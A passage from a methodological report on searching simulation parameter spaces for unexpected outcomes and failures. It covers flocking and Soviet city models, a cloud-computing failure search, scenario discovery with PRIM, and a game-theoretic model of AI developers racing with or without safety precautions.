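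The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it counts occupied cells and the new method is the only one of the four that tries to occupy them. The cells were also only one bird wide on the measure of cluster size, so clusters of 97 and 98 birds counted as different outcomes. Some settings may have reached a new cell by luck, even with 100 replicates, and the search would then have bred new settings from them. The experiment is good evidence that spreading settings evenly does not spread outcomes evenly, but weaker evidence about how many important kinds of behaviour the other methods would miss.

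Stonedahl and Wilensky (2010), in *Finding Forms of Flocking*, had already searched flocking models for behaviours that they named in advance: birds that quickly align, birds that fail to align, flocks that keep changing direction, and V shapes like those of migrating geese. Each target needed its own score. For quick alignment, the search tried to minimise the spread in the birds' velocities after 75 steps. For changes of direction, it tried to maximise the variation in the flock's average velocity between steps 400 and 500.

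Each search used 12,000 runs, about one eight-hundredth as many as a single Pattern Space Exploration. The genetic algorithm found faster alignment than random sampling or hill climbing, which repeatedly alters one setting and keeps the improvements. It did slightly better than hill climbing in the search for changes of direction. Failure to align was so common that all three methods found it almost at once, so random sampling is enough to find a failure like that.

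Stonedahl and Wilensky ran each search at least thirty times, so they could also see what the winning settings had in common. The settings for quick alignment gave birds long-range vision and almost no tendency to move towards one another. The sharpness of turns to avoid collisions varied widely among the winners, which suggests it mattered little. Birds often failed to align because the distance they were set to keep from their neighbours was greater than their range of vision, so they tried to avoid every bird that came into view and never started to align.

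Someone who can name the failure should therefore usually search for it directly, because that takes less computation and produces many examples to compare. Pattern Space Exploration is for failures that nobody has named, but it can only distinguish outcomes that differ on the chosen measures. A V-shaped flock and a round one could have the same cluster size, drift and speed, and would then occupy the same cell.

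### Cities that empty in eleven years

The second experiment used MARIUS, an agent-based model of cities in the Russian Empire and the Soviet Union. Its agents are the 1,145 Soviet cities that had more than 10,000 inhabitants in 1959. In each simulated year, a city produces and consumes goods, trades with other cities according to their size and distance, and gains or loses people as its wealth changes. Each run covers 1959 to 1989. The model has no randomness, so each setting needs only one run.

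An earlier study had calibrated the eight parameters to reproduce those years, when the cities grew and their sizes became more unequal. Chérel and colleagues wanted to know what other outcomes the model could produce. They measured the change in total population, the number of switches between growth and decline, and the inequality of city sizes.

The measure of inequality was the slope of the line relating the logarithm of a city's size to the logarithm of its rank. With a slope of −1, the second-largest city is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of that size, and so on. A steeper slope means the largest cities are bigger relative to the rest. Real countries in recent decades have had slopes between about −0.8 and −1.5.

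The main search tried about 36 million settings at roughly 40 seconds each. That would have taken one processor about 45 years, but a computing grid finished it in about a week. The search found 4,555 distinct outcomes, 95% of them in the first 48,000 hours of computing time and none in the last 250,000. In a shorter comparison with 3.5 million settings for each method, the search found a much wider range of outcomes than Sobol sampling.

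Some of the outcomes were within the range of real countries, and among these, growth and decline each appeared with both rising and falling inequality. Many others were far outside that range. The table compares the calibrated run with five of the nine unusual runs that Chérel and colleagues examined closely, labeled with the letters they used. The simulated cities started with about 84 million people in total. The production exponent controls how a city's output grows with its population. At 1, output per person is the same in every city, and above 1 it is higher in larger cities.

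| Run | Population change | Final slope | Production exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | +66 million | −1.15 | 1.00 |
| C | −68 million | −1.42 | 1.91 |
| D | −47 million | −0.73 | 1.51 |
| E | +500 million or more | −8.77 | 1.66 |
| H | −18 million | −2.54 | 1.14 |
| I | −41 million | −1.90 | 1.58 |

In runs C and D, most cities lost at least 90% of their people by 1970 and then stagnated. Chérel and colleagues count both runs against the model and want to re-examine the assumptions behind them.

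Run E is even stranger, with a slope so steep that the largest city would have more than 400 times the population of the second if the cities followed it exactly. Chérel and colleagues attribute this to the parameter that sets the reward for trading between cities, which was 412 in this run, and conclude that they had allowed it too wide a range. That may be only part of the explanation, because the calibrated value was already 198 and run E also had extreme exponents for production and consumption.

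Run I looks more believable, with a few large cities growing while the rest shrink, and Chérel and colleagues think something like it could happen. But they call the parameter values that produce it unlikely, so the run gives little reason to expect that future.

### Does an absurd outcome refute a model?

Chérel and colleagues base their case for the method on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan can disprove it. Similarly, a model that reproduces the data may have the wrong mechanism, since a different model could often reproduce the same data. Modellers should therefore spend less effort collecting matches and more looking for runs that contradict what people know about the world.

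The comparison with swans is imperfect because a black swan is an observation, while a run of MARIUS is a prediction about how cities would develop if they had certain parameters. The history of Soviet cities contradicts that prediction only if Soviet cities had those parameters. If no cities have ever had them, the prediction could even be correct. An absurd outcome therefore refutes the model only if the parameters that produced it were plausible.

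Chérel and colleagues accept something close to this when they ask for sound behaviour at any "reasonable" parameter values. For MARIUS, however, they deliberately allowed very wide ranges, including values that may be unrealistic. They did so because, although a census records city sizes, nobody can directly measure most of the model's parameters. Raimbault and Pumain describe the same problem in earlier models of cities, where modellers had to estimate parameters by judging whether the results looked plausible. Chérel and colleagues propose starting with wide ranges, looking for absurd outcomes, and then narrowing the ranges or changing the rules.

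Narrowing a parameter's range after an absurd outcome is a sensible way to build a model but a weak way to test one. If modellers can do this every time, no outcome will count against the model's rules. They need evidence about the parameters that does not come from the model's own results.

Such evidence exists for the production exponent. *Calibration of a density-based model of urban morphogenesis* gives a general range of 0.8 to 1.3 for the exponents that relate urban quantities to city size. With an exponent of 1.3, a city ten times larger than another produces twice as much per person, compared with about eight times as much at the 1.91 used in run C. Runs C and D are both well outside the usual range, so the emptying of their cities is poor evidence against the model's rules.

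Run H is a better candidate. All four of its exponents are between 0.8 and 1.3, yet its final slope is much steeper than that of any real country. But it sets both the reward for trading and the fixed cost of trade to zero, which turns off two of the model's mechanisms, so the run counts against a reduced version of MARIUS more than against the full model.

Different settings can also produce the same outcome. Pattern Space Exploration keeps one randomly chosen setting per cell, so it may discard a plausible setting and keep an implausible one with the same result. OpenMOLE's *Explore with OSE* describes a companion method for finding the many settings that produce a single outcome. Each time the method finds a setting that comes close enough to that outcome, it excludes the surrounding part of the parameter space and searches elsewhere. If it found a setting with ordinary exponents and full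 trade that still emptied the cities by 1970, the case against MARIUS would be much stronger.

MAP-Elites, a related algorithm, offers another remedy. It also divides outcomes into cells, but it keeps the setting with the best score in each one, as *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) explains. If an analyst gave higher scores to settings closer to the calibrated values, each cell would hold the least extreme setting the search had found for that outcome. The analyst could then see which failures require extreme assumptions.

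Judging the outcomes is also difficult, because an outcome can be unprecedented without being absurd. Almost every system of cities in the census record has grown, but Russia's cities began to shrink after the Soviet Union fell. An analyst in 1989 who treated every simulation run with shrinking cities as evidence against MARIUS would have rejected the model partly for producing something that was about to happen. Chérel and colleagues therefore treat an unexpected outcome as either a refutation or a prediction, depending on what people later observe. A modeller of AI incidents has a much shorter record, and so will find it harder to tell a refutation from a prediction.

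### Collapse across a network

*How connected is too connected* (Vié and Morales, 2019) applied Pattern Space Exploration to a model of economic collapse. This is the closest model here to one in which an AI incident at one company disrupts others. It has 100 producers, which can stand for people, firms or countries, and each may fail at random. A producer with no partners makes one unit of goods. One with n partners makes 2n units, but makes nothing if it or any partner fails.

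Vié and Morales give the expected output of a producer with n partners as 2n(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the chance that any one producer fails. With a 20% chance of failure, a producer expects to make 0.8 units alone and about 3.3 units with five partners. With twenty partners, it expects to make only about 0.46 units, because all of them are very unlikely to work at once. Vié and Morales define a collapse as the whole network making less than its members could expect to make alone.

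They used Pattern Space Exploration early on to find where the probability of collapse varied, then estimated that probability with 10,000 trials for each setting. As the chance of individual failure rose, the probability of collapse followed an S-shaped curve. Adding links or concentrating them on a few hubs moved the steep middle of the curve to lower failure rates.

Vié and Morales plotted the settings that the search kept and interpreted the blank areas as places where the output varied little. This interpretation is risky because an area can also be blank when settings elsewhere already represent its outcomes. OpenMOLE rates the method low for exploring a model's inputs. The main results don't depend on this interpretation, since they come from the later trials. An analyst of AI oversight could likewise first find which regimes exist, then sample the parameters systematically to locate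 the boundaries between them.

The model is still of limited use for studying cascading incidents. A failure affects only direct partners, and no damage carries over from one trial to the next. If a faulty AI system disrupted its developer's customers, and then their customers, the model would include only the first disruption.

### What counts as a different outcome

The analyst can search for failures without naming them in advance, but has to choose measures that would reveal them. None of the three measures for MARIUS records where people live. A run in which Siberia emptied could therefore share a cell with one in which its population grew rapidly, and the search would keep only one of them.

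*Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) tested how much the choice of measures matters, using Lenia and a related kind of search. With hand-designed measures, the search found a great variety of patterns, but few of the compact ones that researchers call "animals". With measures a program learned from the patterns themselves, it found a wider variety of animals. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020) used one set of measures to judge variety among compact patterns and another for patterns that spread without limit, because each set suited a different kind. The result of novelty search therefore depends partly on the practitioner's beliefs, as *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out.

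Each added measure multiplies the number of cells the search has to fill. With ten intervals per measure, two measures give 100 cells, three give 1,000, and six give a million. Most of the search would then go into filling cells that differ only in unimportant ways.

The width of the cells involves a similar compromise. In the small grid above, outcomes with six and sixty incidents share a cell, so the search could find one with sixty and discard it for one with six. If every number of incidents had its own cell, the search would put as much effort into separating 41 incidents from 42 as into separating none from one. A count of "distinct outcomes" is therefore hard to interpret without the cell size. Repeating the search with cells twice as wide would show whether a finding depends on that choice.

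Taking the median over replicates hides rare outcomes, as it does in a search with a single score. Taking the median of each measure separately can also produce an outcome that no replicate produced. Suppose three replicates end with 10% of developers skipping and eight incidents, 50% skipping and one incident, and 90% skipping and two incidents. The medians are 50% skipping and two incidents, a combination that occurred in none of the three. An analyst who cares about rare disasters could instead use the proportion of replicates that end in disaster as one of the measures.

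Empty cells are harder to interpret than full ones, since a single run is enough to show that an outcome is possible, but a second search method can help. *Calibration of a density-based model of urban morphogenesis* sampled about 80,000 settings of a model of urban growth with a Latin hypercube, then ran Pattern Space Exploration. Both methods found the same lower limit on disorder in the layout of the simulated population at any given level of clustering. This agreement makes it less likely that the region below the limit is empty only because one method missed it, though both could still have missed settings that produce less disorder.

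## Hunting for failures in a cloud-computing simulator

A company that rents out computing power fears that customers will ask for machines and not get them. Because this failure is easy to name, the company can search for it directly, without the broad exploration that Chérel and colleagues applied to flocks and cities. In 2013, Mills, Dabrowski and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this with Koala, their simulator of a cloud-computing service. In *Combining Genetic Algorithms and Simulation to Search for Failure Scenarios*, they used a genetic algorithm to search for settings in which the simulated cloud served as few users as possible.

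Koala's users request virtual machines, which are computers created in software, several of which can share one physical machine. A cloud controller receives each request and chooses a cluster of physical machines to fill it. If no cluster has room, the user tries again for a while, rests, and eventually gives up. Mills and colleagues scored each setting by the proportion of arriving users who gave up. They call this score "anti-fitness" because the algorithm favours settings that are worst for the cloud.

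### 129 parameters in 334 binary digits

The search varied 129 parameters: 34 for the users, 69 for the controllers and physical machines, and 26 for the network. They included how long users wait for a reply, how many machines each cluster has, and how often hardware fails. Mills and colleagues gave each parameter a minimum, a maximum and a step size, which left about six values per parameter and roughly 10<sup>100</sup> possible combinations.

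The algorithm stored each configuration as a string of 334 binary digits. An on/off switch took one digit, and a parameter with ten values took four. Crossover cut two parent strings at three random points and swapped the pieces.

The search ran for 500 generations of 200 settings each, for a total of 100,000 runs, with each setting on its own processor core. The 16 settings that were worst for the cloud passed unchanged into the next generation. To keep the population varied, the algorithm raised the mutation rate when the scores became similar, and after every 200 generations it replaced the other 184 settings with random ones. Each score came from a single run, so luck may have inflated some of the highest scores, as it can in the Anasazi search.

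The random settings in the first generation left about 20% of users unserved on average. The average rose to 79% within eleven generations, then fell back to about 65%, probably because the mutation rate had risen. By generation 7, the search had found a setting that left 82% of users unserved, and by generation 127, one that left 83%. Over the whole search, 84% of runs left at least half of the users unserved.

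Mills, Filliben and Dabrowski's *Using Genetic Algorithms to Search for Failure Scenarios*, an early summary of the project, gives a slightly different result. It lists 130 parameters and reports that more than half of users went unserved in about 75% of 100,000 scenarios, also across 500 generations.

### What made the simulated cloud fail

To find the causes, Mills and colleagues compared the runs that left more than 70% of users unserved with those that left fewer than 15% unserved. For each parameter value, they subtracted its frequency in the second group from its frequency in the first. A value that appeared in 80% of the failing runs and 30% of the successful ones would score 0.5. Most of the 684 values scored close to zero.

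Switching off a procedure that removes "orphans" scored highest, at 0.58. Orphans are virtual machines that run without any user knowing about them, and they can eventually fill the cloud. An orphan can appear when the cloud creates a machine but the confirmation message gets lost. The user asks again, the cloud treats this as a new request, and the original machine keeps running.

The NIST team already knew about this failure. They had found it by accident, according to *Combining Genetic Algorithms & Simulation to Search for Failure Scenarios*, a set of lecture slides by Mills (2016). Dabrowski and Mills had also tested a remedy in Koala, described in *VM Leakage and Orphan Control in Open-Source Clouds*. Their procedures shut down a new machine if no user asks about it within two hours, and repeat unanswered requests to shut machines down. When one message in ten went missing, these procedures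 reduced the share of unserved users from 94.4% to 5.7%.

Searching for a known failure was a sensible way to test the algorithm, but the test was fairly easy. The switch had only two positions, so about half of the random settings in the first generation already had the procedure turned off. Mills and colleagues also did not run a random search of the same size for comparison, so their study does not show how much time the genetic algorithm saved.

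The next-highest score, 0.42, was more surprising. It was for users waiting an average of only 30 seconds for a reply. A reply that arrives after the user has stopped waiting has the same effect as a lost message. Mills and colleagues blamed short waits together with missing orphan control, a combination they had not known about before. The scores alone could not establish this, because each covered only one parameter.

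A second search therefore kept orphan control on. The worst setting still left 82% of users unserved, and 30-second waits now had the highest score. Short waits can evidently overwhelm the cloud even with orphan control, which takes hours to remove an orphan. Long distances between sites and slow network connections made the problem worse.

The first two searches also found clusters that were too small for the demand, and users who retried so often that they soon ran out of patience. For a third search, Mills and colleagues raised the shortest wait between retries from 30 to 90 seconds and the smallest cluster from 200 to 600 machines. Both new minimums still contributed to failures, and the worst setting left 77% of users unserved.

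A designer could respond by running orphan control, building clusters of at least 800 machines for the simulated level of demand, and encouraging users to wait at least two minutes for a reply. The designer can't force users to wait, but can make the cloud reply sooner by limiting how long its controllers wait for one another. After each change, the designer can search again for remaining failures.

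Mills and colleagues ran four searches, which took 74 days in total. Koala had worked reliably for years, but the random settings made it crash so often that the team had to put considerable effort into fixing it before the searches. They recommend the method only when there is enough time before a system's launch and failure would have serious consequences.

### Why 75% is not a risk estimate

As in the Anasazi stress test, the algorithm was searching for failures, so the 75% and 84% figures don't measure how common failures are in the parameter space.

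The last two searches show this. The third search, which looked for failures, produced more than 10,000 runs with over 70% of users unserved and fewer than 1,000 with under 15% unserved. The fourth used the same simulator and the same parameter ranges but looked for settings that served users well. When Mills and colleagues combined the two, they had 14,601 of the failing runs and 42,253 of the successful ones. Successes outnumbered failures only because the fourth search was looking for successes.

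The first generation gives a better idea of how common failures are, because its settings were random. On average, they left about 20% of users unserved. At most 40% of the settings could have left half or more of their users unserved, or the average would have been above 20%. This limit is rough because there were only 200 settings, but 75% and 84% are both far above it.

Even the share of failures among random settings is not the probability of a real outage. Orphan control is either on or off, so random settings turn it off half the time, whereas a real operator has either installed it or not.

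The search can also make a harmless value look like a cause of failure. Settings in later generations share ancestors, so such a value can spread because an early, high-scoring ancestor happened to have it. Ten thousand related failures are therefore much weaker evidence about a cause than the same number of independent ones.

### Turning failing runs into a statement

A list of 84,000 failing runs, each with 129 parameter values, doesn't help a designer much. Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in a 2010 article, turns such a list into a short description of when a policy fails. The analyst holds the policy fixed, varies the uncertain parameters, and marks each run as a failure or a success. An algorithm then looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few parameters that contains many failures and few successes.

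*Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) defines two measures of a box's quality. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Bryant also wants boxes to be easy to interpret, which means using few boxes and restricting only a few parameters. These aims usually conflict, because shrinking a box to exclude successes tends to exclude some failures too.

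Suppose the regulator in the five-developer model audits 20% of developers and fines offenders $25 million, but an audit sometimes misses skipped safety work. The expected fine is then $5 million times the chance that an audit detects skipped work. Developers skip the work if they gain more than the expected fine. The analyst knows only that the gain is between $1 million and $4 million and that an audit has a 50% to 100% chance of detecting skipped work.

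The analyst spreads 1,000 runs evenly over these two parameters and ten others that turn out not to matter. Developers skip in about 150 of the runs, and those runs count as failures. The table compares three possible boxes with the full set of runs.

| Limits | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 100% | 15% |
| Gain above $2.5m, detection below 80% | 300 | 150 | 100% | 50% |
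| Gain above $3m, detection below 70% | 133 | 117 | 78% | 88% |
| Gain above $3.25m, detection below 65% | 75 | 75 | 50% | 100% |

No box has both perfect coverage and perfect density, because the border between failure and success is diagonal and a box's sides are horizontal and vertical. An analyst might choose the box with 88% density and report that the policy usually fails when skipping is worth more than $3 million and audits detect less than 70% of it. The regulator could then raise the fine, improve the audits, or collect evidence on how much they miss.

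The usual algorithm for finding boxes is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every run, then repeatedly cuts a thin slice from one side. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) explains that PRIM tries removing a fixed share of the runs from the top or bottom of each parameter's range. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest density.

With twelve parameters, PRIM has 24 possible first cuts, one at each end of each parameter's range. If each cut removes 10% of the runs, cutting the lowest gains removes 100 successes and no failures, which raises density from 15% to 16.7%. Cutting the highest chances of detection does equally well. Cutting the highest gains would remove about 54 failures and reduce density to 10.7%. A cut on one of the ten irrelevant parameters would remove about 15 failures and leave density unchanged. PRIM therefore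 starts by cutting either the lowest gains or the highest chances of detection, and keeps cutting until few runs remain.

PRIM produces a series of ever smaller boxes, from which the analyst chooses. It can also extend a finished box outwards if this doesn't lower the box's density. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, calls PRIM a "lenient hill climber" because it optimizes only for density and leaves the analyst to consider coverage and interpretability afterwards.

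EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies the method to the 882 runs from Bryant and Lempert's article, 89 of which were cases of interest. One box had four limits, but the analyst removed the limit on the cost of cellulosic fuel, which was not statistically significant. The remaining three limits described scarce biomass, a high price for its substitute, and demand that responds little to price. The final box held 95 runs, including 68 of the 89 cases, for a coverage of 76% and a density of 72%. PRIM found no acceptable second box for the other 21 cases.

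### An even sample after the search

Coverage and density are meaningful only if the runs represent the parameter space fairly, and a genetic algorithm's runs do not. Suppose a genetic algorithm had chosen the 1,000 settings in the audit example. It might have put 800 in the smallest box in the table, 100 in the rest of the largest box, and 100 elsewhere. About 833 runs would fail. The smallest box would appear to have 96% coverage instead of 50%, because the algorithm tried so few settings outside it. The largest box would appear to have 93% density instead of 50%.

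The analyst should therefore use the genetic algorithm to find failures, then draw a new, even sample from the region around them. That region should include plenty of successes so that PRIM can find the border between them and the failures. It should also keep the full range of any parameter with no clear connection to the failure, in case the search narrowed that range by accident.

This order of work helps most when failures are rare. If one setting in a thousand fails, 1,000 runs spread evenly across the whole parameter space will produce about one failure. Suppose a genetic algorithm finds a failure, and the analyst draws a region around it that covers one hundredth of the space. If all the failures lie in that region, 1,000 runs spread evenly across it will produce about a hundred failures, enough for a first attempt at a box.

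The new sample also allows an estimate of how much of the parameter space fails. A failure rate of 10% in one hundredth of the space means at least 0.1% of the whole space fails. The true share could be higher, because the search may have missed failures elsewhere.

With the 200 processor cores and the 90-minute limit per run that Mills and colleagues used, another 1,000 runs of Koala would take less than eight hours, compared with thirty days for their first search.

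The fourth Koala search addressed the shortage of successes in a different way, and it confirmed the main findings of the third. But it added another biased sample. The comparison also excluded every run that left between 15% and 70% of users unserved, where the border between success and failure probably lies.

If a simulation is too slow to run on a large, evenly spread sample of settings, PRIM can produce quite different boxes from different samples. Arzamasov suggests training a machine-learning model on the available runs, using it to predict the outcomes of many more evenly spread settings, and giving those predictions to PRIM. In tests on an electrical-grid simulation and 32 mathematical functions, this cut the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. Because the extra points are only predictions, the method can overlook a small region of failure that the original runs missed.

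### Why a cloud is easier than a government

Koala simulates a system that engineers built and documented. Dabrowski and Mills based its user commands and virtual machine types on Amazon's published descriptions of its cloud service, and its controllers on the open-source program Eucalyptus. Anyone who doubts how Koala chooses a cluster can check the Eucalyptus code. A modeller of AI governance has no such source for how a company decides whether to delay a release.

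Engineers can also test a predicted failure on a real system. They could set up a small cloud, discard one message in ten, and count the users who fail to get a machine, with and without orphan control. Mills and colleagues left tests on real clouds for future work, so they have shown these failures only in Koala. Such tests would harm no one, whereas a regulator can't provoke a serious AI incident to see whether an oversight regime would contain it.

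The effects of a remedy are also easier to predict in cloud computing than in AI governance. Physical machines have no incentive to get around orphan control, but a company facing stricter audits may learn to hide skipped safety work or move abroad, even if the model's rules allow for neither.

Mills and colleagues tested their search on a failure they already knew about, and governance modellers can still do the same. A modeller can build a known failure into a simulation, or use a model simple enough to solve with algebra, and check whether the genetic algorithm finds what it should.

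## An AI race model whose regimes are known exactly

An analyst can test a search method on a model whose regimes are already known. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between AI developers that is simple enough to solve with algebra. In a short race, two formulas divide the parameter space into three regimes, so the analyst can compare the regimes a search finds with the actual ones.

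### The rules of the race

Developers compete in pairs to be the first to dominate some field with AI. A safe developer takes precautions that cost c per round and moves at speed 1, so it finishes the race in W rounds. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In every round the two share a market income, b, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, B, which they split if they tie.

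Skipping precautions carries two risks. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p<sub>r</sub> of a disaster that wipes out everything it earned in the race. In each round, it may also be found out and lose that round's income.

Han and colleagues mostly use a prize of 10,000, an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5. In a 100-round race, the prize is worth 100 per round, so the income and the safety cost hardly matter. The table gives the average payoff per round from the prize alone, with figures for a disaster probability of 0.6.

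| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W = 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)sB/W = 60 | (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)sB/2W = 30 |

An unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize. Because it finishes in fewer rounds, the prize averages 150 per round, but the 60% chance of losing everything reduces the expected value to 60. A developer therefore does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. But if both skip them, each gets 30, less than the 50 each would get if both took them.

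A population of 100 developers plays this game repeatedly. Developers tend to copy those who earn more, following the same imitation formula that Ray uses for scientists, and occasionally try another strategy at random. Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. This strategy makes no difference in a short race, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time the conditional developer responds.

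### Three regimes in a short race

When B/2W is greater than (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)sB/2W, developers are better off if everyone is safe. Cancelling the common terms leaves 1 > s(1 − p<sub>r</sub>), or p<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues call safety the preferred outcome when this holds.

Imitation may still lead developers to a different outcome. Han and colleagues count safety as selected if one safe developer is more likely to take over an unsafe population than one unsafe developer is to take over a safe population. In a large population, the selected strategy is the one that earns more when half of the developers use each. Safe developers then earn B/2W from half of their races and nothing from the rest. Unsafe developers earn (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)sB/W from half and (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)sB/2W from the other half. Safety is therefore selected when 1 > 3s(1 − p<sub>r</sub>), or p<sub>r</sub>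 > 1 − 1/(3s).

Both conditions depend on one number, s(1 − p<sub>r</sub>), which is the unsafe speed multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. If it is above 1, risk-taking is both preferred and selected. If it is below one third, safety is both preferred and selected. Between these values, developers would earn more if they were all safe, but imitation makes them unsafe.

| Unsafe speed | Risk-taking preferred and selected | Safety preferred but not selected | Safety preferred and selected |
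|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | p<sub>r</sub> below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| 3 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.89 | above 0.89 |
| 5 | below 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.93 | above 0.93 |

Han and colleagues conclude that only the middle regime needs regulation. In the low-risk regime, enforcing safety would cost developers money, and in the high-risk regime developers already act safely.

The middle regime grows when more developers enter each race, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. With N developers, the lower boundary does not change and the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N·H<sub>N</sub>·s), where H<sub>N</sub> is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At a speed of s = 1.5, increasing the number of developers from two to five raises the upper boundary from 0.78 to 0.94.

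The formulas are exact only when the prize is overwhelmingly large. For a race of 100 rounds with a 50% chance of being found out in each round, keeping the smaller terms lowers the upper boundary at a speed of 1.5 from 0.78 to about 0.77. An analyst checking a simulation against the formulas should expect small differences like this.

Detection does not appear in either formula. An analyst who varied it would find that audits have almost no effect on a short race, because the model's rules let a developer who is found out lose some income and still win the prize. The analyst might report this as a finding about audits, when it is a result of that rule. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a developer who is found out loses its income for many later rounds. The short-race boundaries stayed the same, because the developer could still win the prize.

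The low-risk regime also depends on the choice to measure payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but reach it sooner. If an analyst counted winnings per race instead, each unsafe developer would expect (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)B/2 from the prize, which is less than B/2 at any risk of disaster. The regime in which everyone gains from risk-taking would then disappear, and imitation would select safety above a disaster probability of two thirds, whatever the speed. Counting per round makes more sense if a developer that finishes early can start another race of equal value than if the prize can be won only once.

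### A long race reverses the advice

In a race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care about their regular income. Speed no longer affects whether safety is preferred, but detection does.

Suppose an unsafe developer has a 30% chance of being found out each round and the probability of disaster is 40%. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round (half of the market income, minus the safety cost), while two unsafe developers each earn about 1.09 after allowing for detection and disaster. Developers would earn about 9% more if all were unsafe, but imitation selects safety because a safe developer takes the whole market for the round when an unsafe rival is found out.

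With these numbers, safety is preferred only when the probability of disaster is above 0.45, but above 0.34 imitation already selects developers who are always safe. Between those values, Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking, for example by monitoring developers less. This is the opposite of the middle regime of a short race, where a regulator should make developers safer.

That recommendation depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues tried letting a disaster hurt the unsafe developer's rival too, and the boundary between preferred outcomes did not move. But the model leaves out losses to anyone outside the race. In the example, a disaster would cancel the 9% gain if outsiders lost about a quarter of what a safe developer earns over the race. The long-race advice is therefore weak for AI disasters that could harm the public.

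### Random sampling finds the middle regime easily

These calculations use the two short-race formulas but do not come from Han and colleagues. Suppose an analyst knows only that the unsafe speed, s, is between 1 and 5 and the disaster probability is between 0 and 1, and treats all values as equally likely. At a given speed, the middle regime runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), which is 2/(3s) of the range of disaster probabilities. Averaging over speeds from 1 to 5 gives ln(5)/6, or about 27% of the parameter space. The low-risk regime fills about 60% and the high-risk regime about 13%.

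Ten random settings would all miss the middle regime only 4% of the time. A thousand would usually be enough to estimate its share to within three percentage points. A genetic algorithm would also find the regime, but no more easily, and its runs could not show how large the regime is.

These shares depend on the ranges. The middle regime would fill 46% of the space if the maximum unsafe speed were 2, but only 17% if it were 10. Neither figure is the probability that a real AI race is in that regime.

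The known share also helps to check a simulation. If 45% of randomly sampled settings ended up in the middle regime in simulation, when the formula gives 27%, the analyst should look for a mistake in the code or the set-up, including the starting population. At a speed of 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.9, for example, the formulas predict safety, but safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only once they make up about 18% of the population. A simulation that starts with everyone unsafe may therefore stay unsafe for a very long time, and the analyst would then put the setting in the wrong regime.

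### How much each parameter matters

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variation in an output among the parameters that cause it. A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance that disappears, on average, when the analyst fixes that parameter. Its total index also includes its interactions, and equals the share that remains, on average, when the analyst fixes every other parameter. For an output Y and a parameter X<sub>i</sub>, the definitions are:

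- first-order index = Var(E[Y | X<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(Y)
- total index = E[Var(Y | all parameters except X<sub>i</sub>)] / Var(Y)

For the race model, let the output be 1 if a setting is in the middle regime and 0 if it isn't. Since 26.8% of settings are in the regime, the variance is 0.268 × 0.732, or about 0.196.

With the speed fixed, the chance of being in the regime is 67% at a speed of 1 and 13% at a speed of 5. Across the range of speeds, this chance has a variance of about 0.017, and dividing by the total variance of 0.196 gives a first-order index of 0.09. Fixing the disaster probability has a larger effect. The chance rises from zero when disaster is impossible to 83% at a disaster probability of 0.8, then falls back to zero at 0.93. Its variance is about 0.062, which gives an index of 0.32. The interaction between the two parameters accounts for the remaining 0.60.

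| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe speed | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Disaster probability | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The interaction is large because the same change in speed can have opposite effects at different disaster probabilities. At a disaster probability of 0.5, the race is in the middle regime only at speeds below 2, so raising the speed past 2 takes it out. At 0.9, the race is in that regime only at speeds above 3.3, so raising the speed past 3.3 brings it in. These effects partly cancel when the analyst averages over all disaster probabilities, which makes speed look unimportant.

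An analyst who looked only at first-order indices might fix the speed and stop studying it, although its total index is 0.68. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends treating a parameter as unimportant only if its total index is close to zero. A model with twelve parameters has 4,095 indices, one for each combination, so most people calculate only the first-order and total index of each parameter. The total indices can add up to more than 1, as they do here, because each interaction counts once for every parameter involved.

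The indices show that both parameters matter, but not where the boundaries are. Varying the disaster probability from 0 to 1 at a speed of 3 would reveal both boundaries, at 0.67 and 0.89. Ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016), in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, compared several methods on a simulation of agents harvesting a shared resource and found that none gave a complete picture. They suggest starting with one-at-a-time variation because it helps reveal the patterns a model produces and the mechanisms behind them. This method can miss interactions, as the audits and fines example showed, so other methods should follow it.

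The standard indices assume that every parameter can vary independently. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) explains that this assumption fails when some parameters exist only if an optional action takes place. For example, a farmer who applies no fertiliser has no dose to vary. Similarly, an AI governance simulation without fines has no fine size to vary, so an analyst may need separate analyses to compare regimes with and without fines.

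### When a genetic algorithm earns its cost

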